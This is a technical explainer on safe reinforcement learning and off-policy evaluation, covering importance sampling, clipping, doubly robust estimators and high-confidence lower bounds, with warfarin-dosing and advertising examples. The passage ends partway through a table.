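# Safe policy learning and biased-but-safe off-policy estimators in reinforcement learning

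## Background: policies, recorded decisions and the meanings of "safe"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that produces rules for making decisions, often long sequences of them. A program tries actions and observes what follows, or it works from records of actions that people or other programs took, and it adjusts the rule to improve outcomes. Trying actions is a poor way to learn when a mistake can injure someone. Learning from records avoids that danger, but the records show only the results of the old decisions, so anyone evaluating a new rule has to infer how it would perform.

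Safe policy learning is the study of how to keep a decision rule from doing harm, both while a program learns it and after people start to rely on it. It includes work on estimators that use old data to predict how well an untried rule would perform. Some of these estimators have a known bias toward caution, so that they seldom make a bad rule look good.

### A dosing rule as a decision problem

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The right dose varies widely from person to person, so clinicians check each patient regularly with a blood test, the INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. The target for most of these patients is between 2 and 3. Clots are the main risk below that range, and bleeding is the main risk above it. At each visit the clinician considers the latest INR, the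 current dose, and the patient's age and other drugs, then raises, lowers or keeps the dose.

The state is what the clinician knows at a visit, and the action is the chosen dose. The reward is a number that scores what follows, for instance 1 if the next INR is in range and 0 if it is not. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. One patient's course of treatment is a run, or trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a patient who is in range, then out, then in again has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the patients who might come and the ways they might respond.

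An average over patients can look good while some of them do badly. *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* tested a learned warfarin rule on simulated patients and found that it tended to overshoot the target range. The starting data did not distinguish weak responders from strong ones, so to bring the weakest into range, the rule had to start everyone with the same recorded features on a high dose. This pushed the strong responders above the range until later dose cuts brought them back.

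The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The value of a policy over a run of steps 0 to $H$ is then

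$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. For example, last week's warfarin still affects the body this week, so a state that omits it breaks the condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that shaped much of the later work, derives its methods for the more general case in which the policy receives only an observation of the state, because real problems rarely fit the stricter model exactly.

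With a single decision and no next state, the model reduces to a contextual bandit. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* models warfarin dosing this way. The context is a patient's demographic, physiological and genetic features, and the action is one of three weekly doses: low (under 21 mg), medium (21 to 49 mg) or high (over 49 mg). A bandit is far easier to analyse, but it leaves out how today's dose affects later choices. Old records are also harder to use when decisions come in sequence. If a new policy agrees with the old one at half of all visits, independently across visits, a one-visit record matches the new policy half the time, but a ten-visit record matches it throughout only once in 1,024.

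### Learning by acting and learning from records

In classic reinforcement learning, the program runs its current policy, collects the results, updates the policy and repeats. Levine and colleagues call this the online setting and contrast it with offline learning, where the program trains on a data set collected once and does not act until deployment. Some methods fall between the two because they keep acting but also reuse data from earlier policies. The case for offline learning is strongest where acting is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine and driving. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a clinical trial, where researchers cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges.

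Offline learning can draw on a lot of data. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* trained and evaluated a dosing policy on 892,333 pairs of dose and response from the warfarin groups of four large drug trials. Those groups included 28,232 patients, followed for a median of 22.2 months.

A case like this involves three policies. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records, here the dosing practice of the clinicians in the trials. The target policy is the new rule that the researchers want to evaluate or learn. The baseline policy is what a clinic does now, and a replacement must not perform worse than it. The baseline and behaviour policies are often the same, but if a clinic has changed its protocol since the trials, or never took part in them, the records do not describe its baseline.

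A program that learns by acting can try an action to find out what it does. A program that learns offline, from recorded decisions, depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions the target policy would take. If no clinician ever gave a frail patient a high dose, collecting more records of the same kind won't help estimate the effect of that dose, and any estimate must rely on an assumption.

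Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's value from data collected under a behaviour policy. For example, *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained an insulin-dosing policy on 5,228 patients. On 920 others, it estimated the policy's mean reward at 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians. In an external validation on 649 patients, the figures were −0.63 for the policy and −1.02 for the clinicians, so the policy's lead fell from 1.29 to 0.39. The clinicians' figures come from treatment the patients received, but the policy's are off-policy estimates because it had not treated these patients. How far anyone can act on such estimates depends on the estimator.

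### Why an estimate that is right on average can mislead

An estimator computes a number from data, and a different sample of patients would give a different number. Bias is the difference between the average of these numbers over all possible samples and the true value. Variance measures how widely the numbers scatter. Thomas distinguishes an unbiased estimator, whose average equals the true value, from a consistent one, which converges to the true value as the data grow. Neither property implies the other. For example, if each measurement of a quantity is unbiased, using only the first gives an unbiased estimate, but that estimate doesn't improve as more measurements are taken.

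An unbiased estimator can still lead to unsafe decisions, as an invented example shows. Clinicians give an unusually high starting dose to 1 patient in 100, chosen at random. The high dose brings 50% of the patients who take it into range, while the usual treatment brings 70%. A hospital uses 50 records to decide whether to give everyone the high dose. The standard unbiased estimator counts each high-dose record 100 times to make up for its rarity (the factor of 100 is an importance weight). About 78% of the time, the records contain no high-dose success and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is at least 2, although no success rate can exceed 1. The estimates average exactly 0.5 over all possible data sets, which is the correct success rate, but no single data set gives that estimate. A hospital that switches whenever the estimate exceeds 0.7 will adopt the worse treatment about 22%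 of the time.

The risk of choosing a worse policy is much higher when the hospital compares many candidates, because picking the highest estimate favors policies that were overestimated by chance. Suppose the hospital considers twenty policies of this kind, each built on a different rare dose with the same chances, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The probability that at least one looks better than the usual treatment is now above 99%, even though all twenty are worse.

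One remedy is to accept a pessimistic bias, which on average makes a policy look worse than it is. Capping how much any single record can count would remove most of the hospital's false alarms and lower the average estimate to well below 0.5. However, it would also make a rare dose that really was better look poor.

A second remedy is to report a lower confidence bound in place of a best guess. This is a number $L(D)$, computed from the data $D$, with

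$$\Pr\big(L(D) \le J(\pi)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% bound. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) makes the case for it directly: a high predicted value is not enough reason to run a policy, and what one wants is a lower bound that is correct with a confidence fixed in advance. The difference matters most when the recorded actions had small probabilities, since that is where *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) locates the high variance of the usual estimate. A bound can of course be valid and useless. For a success rate, "at least 0" is never wrong. Much of the research is an effort to push the bound up towards the true value without breaking the promise.

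The probability in that promise is over the data that might have been collected, because a policy's value is fixed and any given bound either lies below it or does not. If many hospitals each computed a 95% bound from their own records, we would expect at most about one in twenty to get a bound above the true value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore insist that to call a policy safe is to state a belief based on the data, not to describe the policy itself. Calling a policy safe also assumes that the future resembles the past. Thomas mentions bacteria that become resistant to a drug after the records end. The old data would then make the drug look better than it now is, and the confidence level does not account for that change.

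### Four meanings of "safe"

The term "safe RL" is heavily overloaded, as *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The most widely used definition, from *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), is learning policies that maximize expected return where it matters to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers both safety during learning and safety during deployment, which need different methods.

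"Safe" can mean that a program causes few harmful events during training. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls this safe exploration. It concerns every policy the program runs before the final one, including the early ones, when it has learned the least.

A deployed policy is safe in one sense if it keeps its cost below a set limit. Cost is a signal, separate from reward, that measures harm or rule-breaking. This requirement is usually formalized as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost under the limit.

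One meaning of "safe" is that a new policy is, with a stated probability, no worse than the old one. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with value below a chosen level, such as the baseline's, is at most $\delta$. An algorithm that never changes the policy meets this definition, so the definition is of interest only together with evidence that a safe algorithm also finds improvements. This requirement is much weaker than near-optimality. For a gridworld, a toy problem in which a program walks across a small board, Thomas cites an algorithm that needs roughly $10^{17}$ time steps to guarantee a near-optimal policy. The methods in Thomas's dissertation reach a high-confidence improvement on a similar board after about $10^3$ time steps.

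In a more technical sense, a learning rule is "safe" if its repeated updates lead to the correct values however far apart the behaviour and target policies are. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) uses the word this way and does not apply it to an earlier method that converges only when the two policies are close. Safety in this sense does not necessarily make any patient better off, because the rule can converge to the correct value of a dangerous policy.

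A method can be safe in one of these senses and fail in the others. Training on old records harms nobody during training, but the resulting policy may still be lethal on its first day of use. Conversely, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms for constrained problems meet their limit only once they have converged and may break it repeatedly before then. A policy that never prescribes warfarin meets any limit on bleeding caused by the drug, but it performs worse than the baseline because it leaves patients at risk of stroke. A policy that certainly improves on the baseline may still break a limit on harm if the baseline was already breaking it.

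All four senses also take the reward and the cost as given. Thomas quotes Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine gives its owner what they asked for, which may differ from what they intended. If a clinic scores a policy on INR readings alone, a guarantee about the policy's value covers only those readings.

### Guarantees in expectation and with high probability

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over runs, so a policy can meet it and still have rare catastrophic runs. If the limit is 1, a policy with a cost of exactly 1 in every run meets it, and so does a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 in the remaining run. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to the standard constraint for this reason and instead limits a function of each run's total cost, such as a smooth approximation of the probability that the total exceeds a threshold.

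A guarantee that holds "with high probability" often still allows a single run to exceed the cost limit, because the probability refers to something other than the cost of one run. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every policy their algorithm runs during training keeps its expected cost under the limit. This probability is over the data collected and the environment models the algorithm samples. The guarantee for each policy covers only its average cost, and they state that a single run may exceed the limit. The proof also assumes that at least one policy is known in advance to be safe under every model of the environment that prior knowledge allows.

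Safe policy improvement leaves the same two risks. A 95% guarantee that a new warfarin policy has at least the value of the old one allows a 5% chance that unrepresentative data led the algorithm to choose a worse policy. Even if the new policy is at least as good on average, some patients could have done better under the old one.

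## Reweighting old data and clipping the weights (before 2015)

Importance sampling reweights records by importance weights, like the factor of 100 in the hospital example above. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) traces the technique to two 1949 papers, by Metropolis and Ulam and by Kahn and Harris. Precup, Sutton and Singh brought it into off-policy reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000). Importance sampling estimates vary so widely that researchers soon began to alter the weights. Each alteration biases the estimates, and for safety the direction of the bias matters as much as its size.

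### Why the reweighted average is unbiased

Consider a single decision in state $s$. The behaviour policy takes action $a$ with probability $b(a \mid s)$, the target policy takes it with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the action's mean reward is $\bar r(s,a)$. Multiplying and dividing each term of the target policy's value by $b(a \mid s)$ gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\bar r(s,a) = \sum_a b(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\,\bar r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_b[w R], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}.$$

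The right-hand side is an average over data that the behaviour policy produces, which is the data we have. Each recorded reward times its importance weight $w$ is therefore correct in expectation, and so is the mean over $n$ records:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i.$$

The division works only if $b(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$, a condition called full coverage. An action that the behaviour policy never takes contributes nothing to the average, however often the target policy would take it. The derivation also assumes that we know $b(a \mid s)$, which statisticians call the propensity. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that knowing the propensity does not by itself make the estimate causal. Roughly, the records must also contain whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

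Suppose the behaviour policy picks action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time, while the target policy picks A 10% of the time and B 90%. A always gives a reward of 0.5 and B always gives 0.8. The target policy's true value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, and the behaviour policy's is 0.503. Each A record has a weight of 0.1/0.99, about 0.10, and each B record has a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90.

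With 100 records, the unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.72, nearly as large as the value it estimates. The estimate is 0.05 in the 37% of data sets with no B record and exactly 0.77 in those with one. With two B records it is 1.49, although no action gives a reward above 0.8.

The rewards in this example have no randomness, so all the error comes from chance variation in the number of B records. *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2015) shows that, for a problem with one state, the mean squared error is exactly $(V_1 + V_2)/n$, where $V_1$ comes from noise in the rewards and $V_2$ from differences between the actions' weighted mean rewards. In this example, $V_1$ is zero and $V_2$ is about 51.

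A better formula can remove much of this error, but not all of it. An action with probability $p$ is missing from all $n$ records with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the records then contain no information about its mean reward. Li and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimator. For the two-action problem with 100 records, if mean rewards are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is a root mean squared error of about 0.27.

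### Why weights multiply over a long run

For a sequence of decisions, the weight compares the probabilities of whole runs. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a run as the probability of its starting state times, for each step, the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. The starting state and the transitions follow the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

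$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This cancellation is the method's main advantage because it lets an analyst evaluate a warfarin policy without a model of how the drug acts on a patient. The drawback is that each weight is a product of as many ratios as there are decisions.

Two policies from an experiment by Precup and colleagues show how quickly the product of ratios spreads out. The target policy takes the first of two actions with probability 0.8, and the behaviour policy takes each with probability 0.5, so each step multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. After 50 steps, a run with 25 of each action has a weight of about 0.000014, and a run that took the first action every time has a weight of about 16 billion. The average weight is still 1, but nearly all of it comes from runs that almost never occur. The mean squared weight grows by a constant factor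 at each step, here 1.36, and reaches about 22 after ten steps. If the behaviour policy instead takes the first action only 20% of the time, the factor is 3.25 and the mean squared weight reaches about 131,000 after ten steps.

Some of this variance is unnecessary. A reward at step $t$ can't depend on actions taken later, so there is no reason to multiply it by their ratios. The per-decision estimator that Precup and colleagues introduced leaves them out:

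$$\hat J_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_{i,t} \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})}{b(a_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})}.$$

The estimator is still unbiased because, given everything up to step $t$, the product of the later ratios has an expected value of 1. Leaving out the later ratios reduces the mean squared weight most for early rewards. With the uniform behaviour policy, the mean squared weight on the third reward is 1.36³, about 2.5, however long the run continues. The weight on the last reward doesn't change, since it contains every ratio.

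Precup and colleagues compared their estimators on 100 randomly generated problems with 100 states each, using up to 1,000 runs. Plain importance sampling was slow and erratic. The per-decision form did fairly well in the long term when the behaviour policy chose actions evenly, but it was slow when the behaviour policy's preferences were the reverse of the target's. Tree backup, which fills in the actions not taken with current estimates of their value and doesn't use the behaviour policy's probabilities, did best in the medium and long term. With few runs, a weighted form of importance sampling was slightly better than tree backup.

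### Dividing by the total weight

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalized, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A huge weight now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which reduces its effect. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the two-action example, its standard deviation is about 0.13, less than a fifth of the unbiased estimator's.

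The estimator is consistent, but in small samples it is biased towards the behaviour policy's value. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the recorded reward, whose expected value is the behaviour policy's value. As records are added, the expected estimate moves towards the target policy's value. With 100 records in the example, the estimate averages about 0.68, between the behaviour policy's 0.503 and the target policy's 0.77.

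That bias is pessimistic only because the target policy is better than the behaviour policy. If A gives a reward of 0.8 and B gives 0.5, the target policy's value is 0.53 and the behaviour policy's is 0.797. The weighted estimate then averages about 0.62, which is too high. In the 37% of data sets with no B record, the estimate is 0.8, so the target policy looks as good as the behaviour policy when it is much worse. Weighted importance sampling is often the more accurate choice, but it is least trustworthy when the target policy is worse than the behaviour policy, which is the case that matters for safety.

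### Effective sample size

A large data set can hold very little information about a target policy if a few records carry most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if one record has all the weight. In the example with one B among 100 records, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 8,101. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000/8,101, or about 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one record.

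The effective sample size (ESS) is still in everyday use. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use it at Meta as a warning sign when they compare candidate policies for ranking ads. They report ESS divided by $n$. A value near 1 suggests that the logged data and the candidate policies overlap well, and a value far below 1 means that a few records dominate. Meta's ad system has no logged probabilities to divide by, because steps after the ranking, such as caching and audience targeting, change which ad a user sees and leave no record. The team instead trains a classifier to tell which policy an ad impression came from and computes the weights from its predictions, so the ESS is only as reliable as the classifier.

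Even with exact weights, a high effective sample size can be misleading. If the 100 records contain no B, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, the highest possible, although the data contain no examples of the action that the target policy takes 90% of the time. A useful second check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 but here is 0.10.

### Clipping and the direction of its bias

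Clipping replaces each weight $w$ by $\min(w, c)$ for some maximum $c$. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) analysed clipping for statistical simulation, where the samples come from a convenient distribution instead of an old policy. The maximum has to grow with the sample size $n$ for the bias to disappear, but more slowly than $n$ for the variance to disappear too. Ionides recommends $c = \sqrt{n}$ as a general choice. A maximum of zero gives an estimate that is always 0 and so has no variance, as *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) notes for a similar method that caps the whole weighted term.

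With 100 records, the square-root rule gives a maximum of 10. The table compares three estimators on the two-action problem, where the true value is 0.77.

| B records among 100 | Chance | Unbiased | Weighted | Clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.49 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Mean over all data sets | | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
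| Standard deviation | | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Clipping cuts the standard deviation by a factor of nine and lowers the mean to 0.13. The clipped estimator has a slightly smaller root mean squared error than the unbiased one, about 0.64 against 0.72, but they differ in how often they overestimate. The unbiased estimate is at least 1.49 in about a quarter of data sets. The clipped estimate exceeds the true value only if the data set contains ten or more B records, which has a probability of less than one in ten million.

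When rewards are non-negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate. For every record, $\min(w,c) \le w$. Multiplying both sides by a reward $R \ge 0$ keeps the inequality, and so does taking the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[\min(w,c)\,R] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_b[w R] \;\le\; J(\pi).$$

The last step is an equality under full coverage, and without it the inequality still holds because the terms missing from the middle expression are non-negative. The size of the bias is the expected value of the part cut off, $\mathbb{E}_b[\max(w-c,0)\,R]$. In the example this is 0.01 × 80 × 0.8 = 0.64, the gap between 0.77 and 0.13. The same argument applies to a whole run if $w$ is the run's weight and $R$ is its return.

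Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, chose policies using an estimator that puts a floor $\tau$ under the behaviour policy's estimated probabilities. For a target policy that always picks one action per context, the weight is 1 divided by that probability, so the floor caps the weight at $1/\tau$. They proved that if the probabilities are correct, the expected estimate never exceeds the policy's true value. A learning algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest estimate is therefore less likely to choose one that only looks good because its actions are rare in the data.

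Strehl and colleagues tested the estimator on a month of advertising logs, with 35 million events for training and 19 million for testing. For a policy that picked at random among the ads seen on a page, the estimated click rate was 0.0154 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.0111 with a floor of 0.05. Heavier clipping alone therefore cut the estimate by more than a quarter. The best learned policy scored 0.0193, clearly above random choice but below the live system's observed rate of 0.0213. They caution against comparing the last two figures directly, because the estimate is biased downwards and the live system could show only the ads available at the time. The test could therefore be used to rank new policies, but it gave no grounds for replacing the live system.

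The protection also depends on accurate estimates of the probabilities. If the true probability of an action is 0.06 and the analyst estimates it at 0.05, a floor of 0.05 doesn't change that estimate, and the action's estimated contribution is on average 20% too high.

Bottou and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, go further and set any weight above a limit to zero. They show that if every reward lies between 0 and $M$, the part of the value this leaves out is between 0 and $M$ times the target policy's probability of choosing the excluded actions. In the two-action example, with a limit of 10 and $M = 1$, excluding the B records leaves an estimate of 0.05. The target policy picks B 90% of the time, so its true value lies between 0.05 and 0.95. More records from the same behaviour policy would reduce the uncertainty in the 0.05 itself, but they wouldn't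 narrow that range while the limit stays at 10, because its width comes from poor coverage. An analyst can compare the two sources of uncertainty to decide whether to collect more records or try different actions.

The team tested the method on Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used score thresholds to decide which ads to show prominently. They multiplied the thresholds by random factors, mostly between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used these data to predict the effect of lowering the thresholds by about 18%, and the prediction closely matched the results from a separate group of pages that ran with the lower thresholds. The intervals widened sharply outside the range the random factors covered. The result is strong evidence for the method under favourable conditions, since the engineers had designed the randomness and knew its exact probabilities.

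An estimator that is pessimistic on average can still overestimate a policy's value on a single data set. To limit that risk, an analyst needs a confidence bound on the clipped returns, which researchers supplied in 2015. Later estimators also smoothed the weights instead of cutting them off abruptly at a maximum.

### When clipping hides harm

The proof fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose A pays −0.5 and B pays −0.8, as they might if rewards measured injuries. The target policy's true value is −0.77 and the behaviour policy's is −0.503, so switching to the target policy would do harm. But clipping the weights at 10 gives a mean estimate of −0.13 for the target policy, which makes it look much better than the behaviour policy. This happens because the large weights that are clipped belong to the worst outcomes.

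Negative rewards do occur in medical work, as in the insulin study described earlier.

The remedy is to add a constant $k$ that makes every possible reward non-negative, clip, and subtract the constant again:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(w_i, c)\,(r_i + k) \;-\; k.$$

With $k = 1$, A contributes 0.5 and B contributes 0.2. The clipped mean is 0.07, and subtracting 1 gives an estimate of −0.93. This is below the true value of −0.77, as expected, and below the old policy's −0.503, so the harmful policy no longer looks like an improvement.

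The constant must be large enough to offset the worst reward that could occur, which may be worse than any in the records. It should be no larger than that, because every extra unit lowers the expected estimate by 1 minus the average clipped weight. That difference is 0.8 in this example, so $k = 10$ would give −8.13, which is too low to be useful. When runs differ in length, it is safer to add the constant once to each run's return, because adding it to every reward would favor policies that make runs last longer.

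Costs measured separately from the reward are usually non-negative, so clipping the weights lowers the estimated cost and can make a policy that exceeds its cost limit appear to stay within it. If no cost can exceed $M$, the analyst can treat $M$ minus the cost as the reward, clip as before, and subtract the result from $M$. On average, the resulting estimate is at least as high as the true cost.

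### Adding a model of the rewards

With importance sampling, 100 records of A provide no information about B. The direct method can at least give a rough estimate, because it fits a model that predicts rewards from the features of a case and an action. It then averages the model's predictions over the actions the target policy would take. This estimate has low variance, but the model may be poor where there is little data. In the advertising study, Strehl and colleagues tried a policy that chose whichever ad such a model rated highest. The policy's estimated click rate was zero, and its choices were implausible on inspection.

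Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches, using a form that statisticians had proposed for regression in 1976. Written with importance weights, and with $\hat q(s,a)$ for the predicted reward, the estimator is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

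The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 for A but predicts 0.6 for B, whose true reward is 0.8. The direct method then gives 0.59. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.77, the true value. Its standard deviation is about 0.18, compared with 0.72 for weighting alone, because a weight of 90 multiplies an error of 0.2 instead of a reward of 0.8.

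The estimator's bias is the average product of the error in the predicted reward and the relative error in the behaviour policy's probability. It is named for being unbiased when either error is zero. If predictions are too high by 0.1 and the relative error is 10% throughout, the bias has a magnitude of only 0.01.

Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on nine public classification data sets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen label per example. Its root mean squared error was lower than that of importance sampling on seven data sets, equal on one and slightly higher on one. The direct method had by far the largest bias. The tests were easy for importance sampling, however, because the probability of choosing each label was known exactly and, with at most 26 equally likely labels, no weight exceeded 26. Doubly robust estimation was still competitive in 2026,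 when a reward model with a doubly robust correction was the most accurate at picking the best candidate policy in tests by Malmir and colleagues on Meta's production traffic.

A doubly robust estimator can still overestimate a policy's value. If the model predicts a reward of 1.0 for B and the records contain no B, the estimate is 0.95, well above the true 0.77. Clipping doesn't restore the safety margin, because the weights now multiply prediction errors, which can be negative even when every reward is positive. With a maximum weight of 10, this estimate averages 0.93, because clipping removes most of the correction that would have lowered it. The proof for clipped weights applies here only if the model never overestimates the mean reward of the actions whose weights are clipped.

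## A guaranteed lower bound before deployment (2015)

Clipped estimates are low on average, but any one of them can be too high. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used clipped returns to derive a lower confidence bound that holds even for small samples. In a second paper that year, they built a learning algorithm that returns a new policy only if such a bound on its performance is at least as high as the baseline.

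### How the bound works

The method first rescales each run's return to between 0 and 1, using known lower and upper limits on returns. This removes negative returns, which could otherwise make a harmful policy look better than it is after clipping. Multiplying the rescaled return $R_i$ by the run's importance weight $w_i$ gives a weighted return $X_i = w_i R_i$. Under full coverage, its mean is the target policy's value $J(\pi)$.

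Turning an average into a bound takes a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. If every $X_i$ lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \;-\; b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The difficulty is $b$, the largest possible weighted return, which can be enormous over a long run. A large $b$ loosens the bound even if no recorded weighted return comes near it. Maurer and Pontil's 2009 empirical Bernstein inequality relies mainly on the sample variance, but it still contains a term proportional to $b/n$.

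Thomas and colleagues cut each weighted return down to a threshold $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$, and applied the empirical Bernstein inequality to the results. With the same threshold for every run, the bound is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the $Y_i$. The first term is the average clipped return. The second allows for rare large values that the sample may have missed. It grows with $c$ and shrinks roughly as $1/n$. The third allows for the scatter in the data and shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The factor $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.7 for 95% confidence and 5.3 for 99%.

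The proof starts by dividing the clipped returns by $c$, which puts them between 0 and 1, as the Bernstein inequality requires. The inequality then gives a lower bound on their mean. Clipping can only lower the mean, so this is also a lower bound on $J(\pi)$. Gaps in coverage also lower the mean, so the bound holds even without full coverage.

A large threshold $c$ loosens the bound through the second and third terms, while a small one lowers the first term. The theorem holds only if $c$ doesn't depend on the data used to compute the bound, because otherwise an analyst could pick whichever $c$ happened to make the policy look good. The method therefore sets aside 1/20 of the runs, uses them to predict which $c$ will give the highest bound, and computes the bound from the other 19/20. Thomas and colleagues concede that this way of choosing $c$ is ad hoc.

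### Mountain car and web advertising

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 runs of up to 20 steps under a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a somewhat better one. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, but Thomas and colleagues put the largest possible value at about $10^{9.4}$, because a ratio of nearly 3 at each of 20 steps multiplies to billions.

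| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Clipped returns with empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein without clipping | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

All four bounds are valid, but the last two are useless for a quantity that can't be negative. (Both imply a maximum nearer 1.5 billion than $10^{9.4}$, which is 2.5 billion, but the ranking would be the same with either.) Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of the sample and depends on the largest observed value, not the largest possible, but it requires all the runs to come from one behaviour policy. The new bound doesn't, because its general form allows a different threshold for each run. The best threshold here was about 100, which reduces the allowance for rare large values to about 0.009.

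The second test used a simulator that Adobe trained on data from a large company's website. At each of 20 steps, a policy saw 31 numbers describing a user and chose between two classes of advertisement. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per run and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. With 2 million runs, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. The researchers considered this too small a gain to justify the cost of switching, so they collected 3 million more runs, which raised the bound to 0.0803. Another million runs, this time using the new policy, raised it to about 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a typo).

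Two million runs is a lot of data for one comparison, although the website had several hundred thousand visitors a day. Clicks were rare, so most runs contained none and provided little information about either policy.

### The two-action example at 95% confidence

In the two-action problem from the previous section, the target policy's value is 0.77 and the behaviour policy's is 0.503. The weighted return is about 0.05 for an A record and 72 for a B record, and its variance is about 51. The figures in the table hold if the sample mean and variance equal the true ones and no returns are clipped, which means setting $c$ to 72.

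| Records | Average | Allowance for rare values | Allowance for scatter | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.770 | 0.620 | 0.615 | −0.465 |
| 10,000 | 0.770 | 0.062 | 0.194 | 0.514 |

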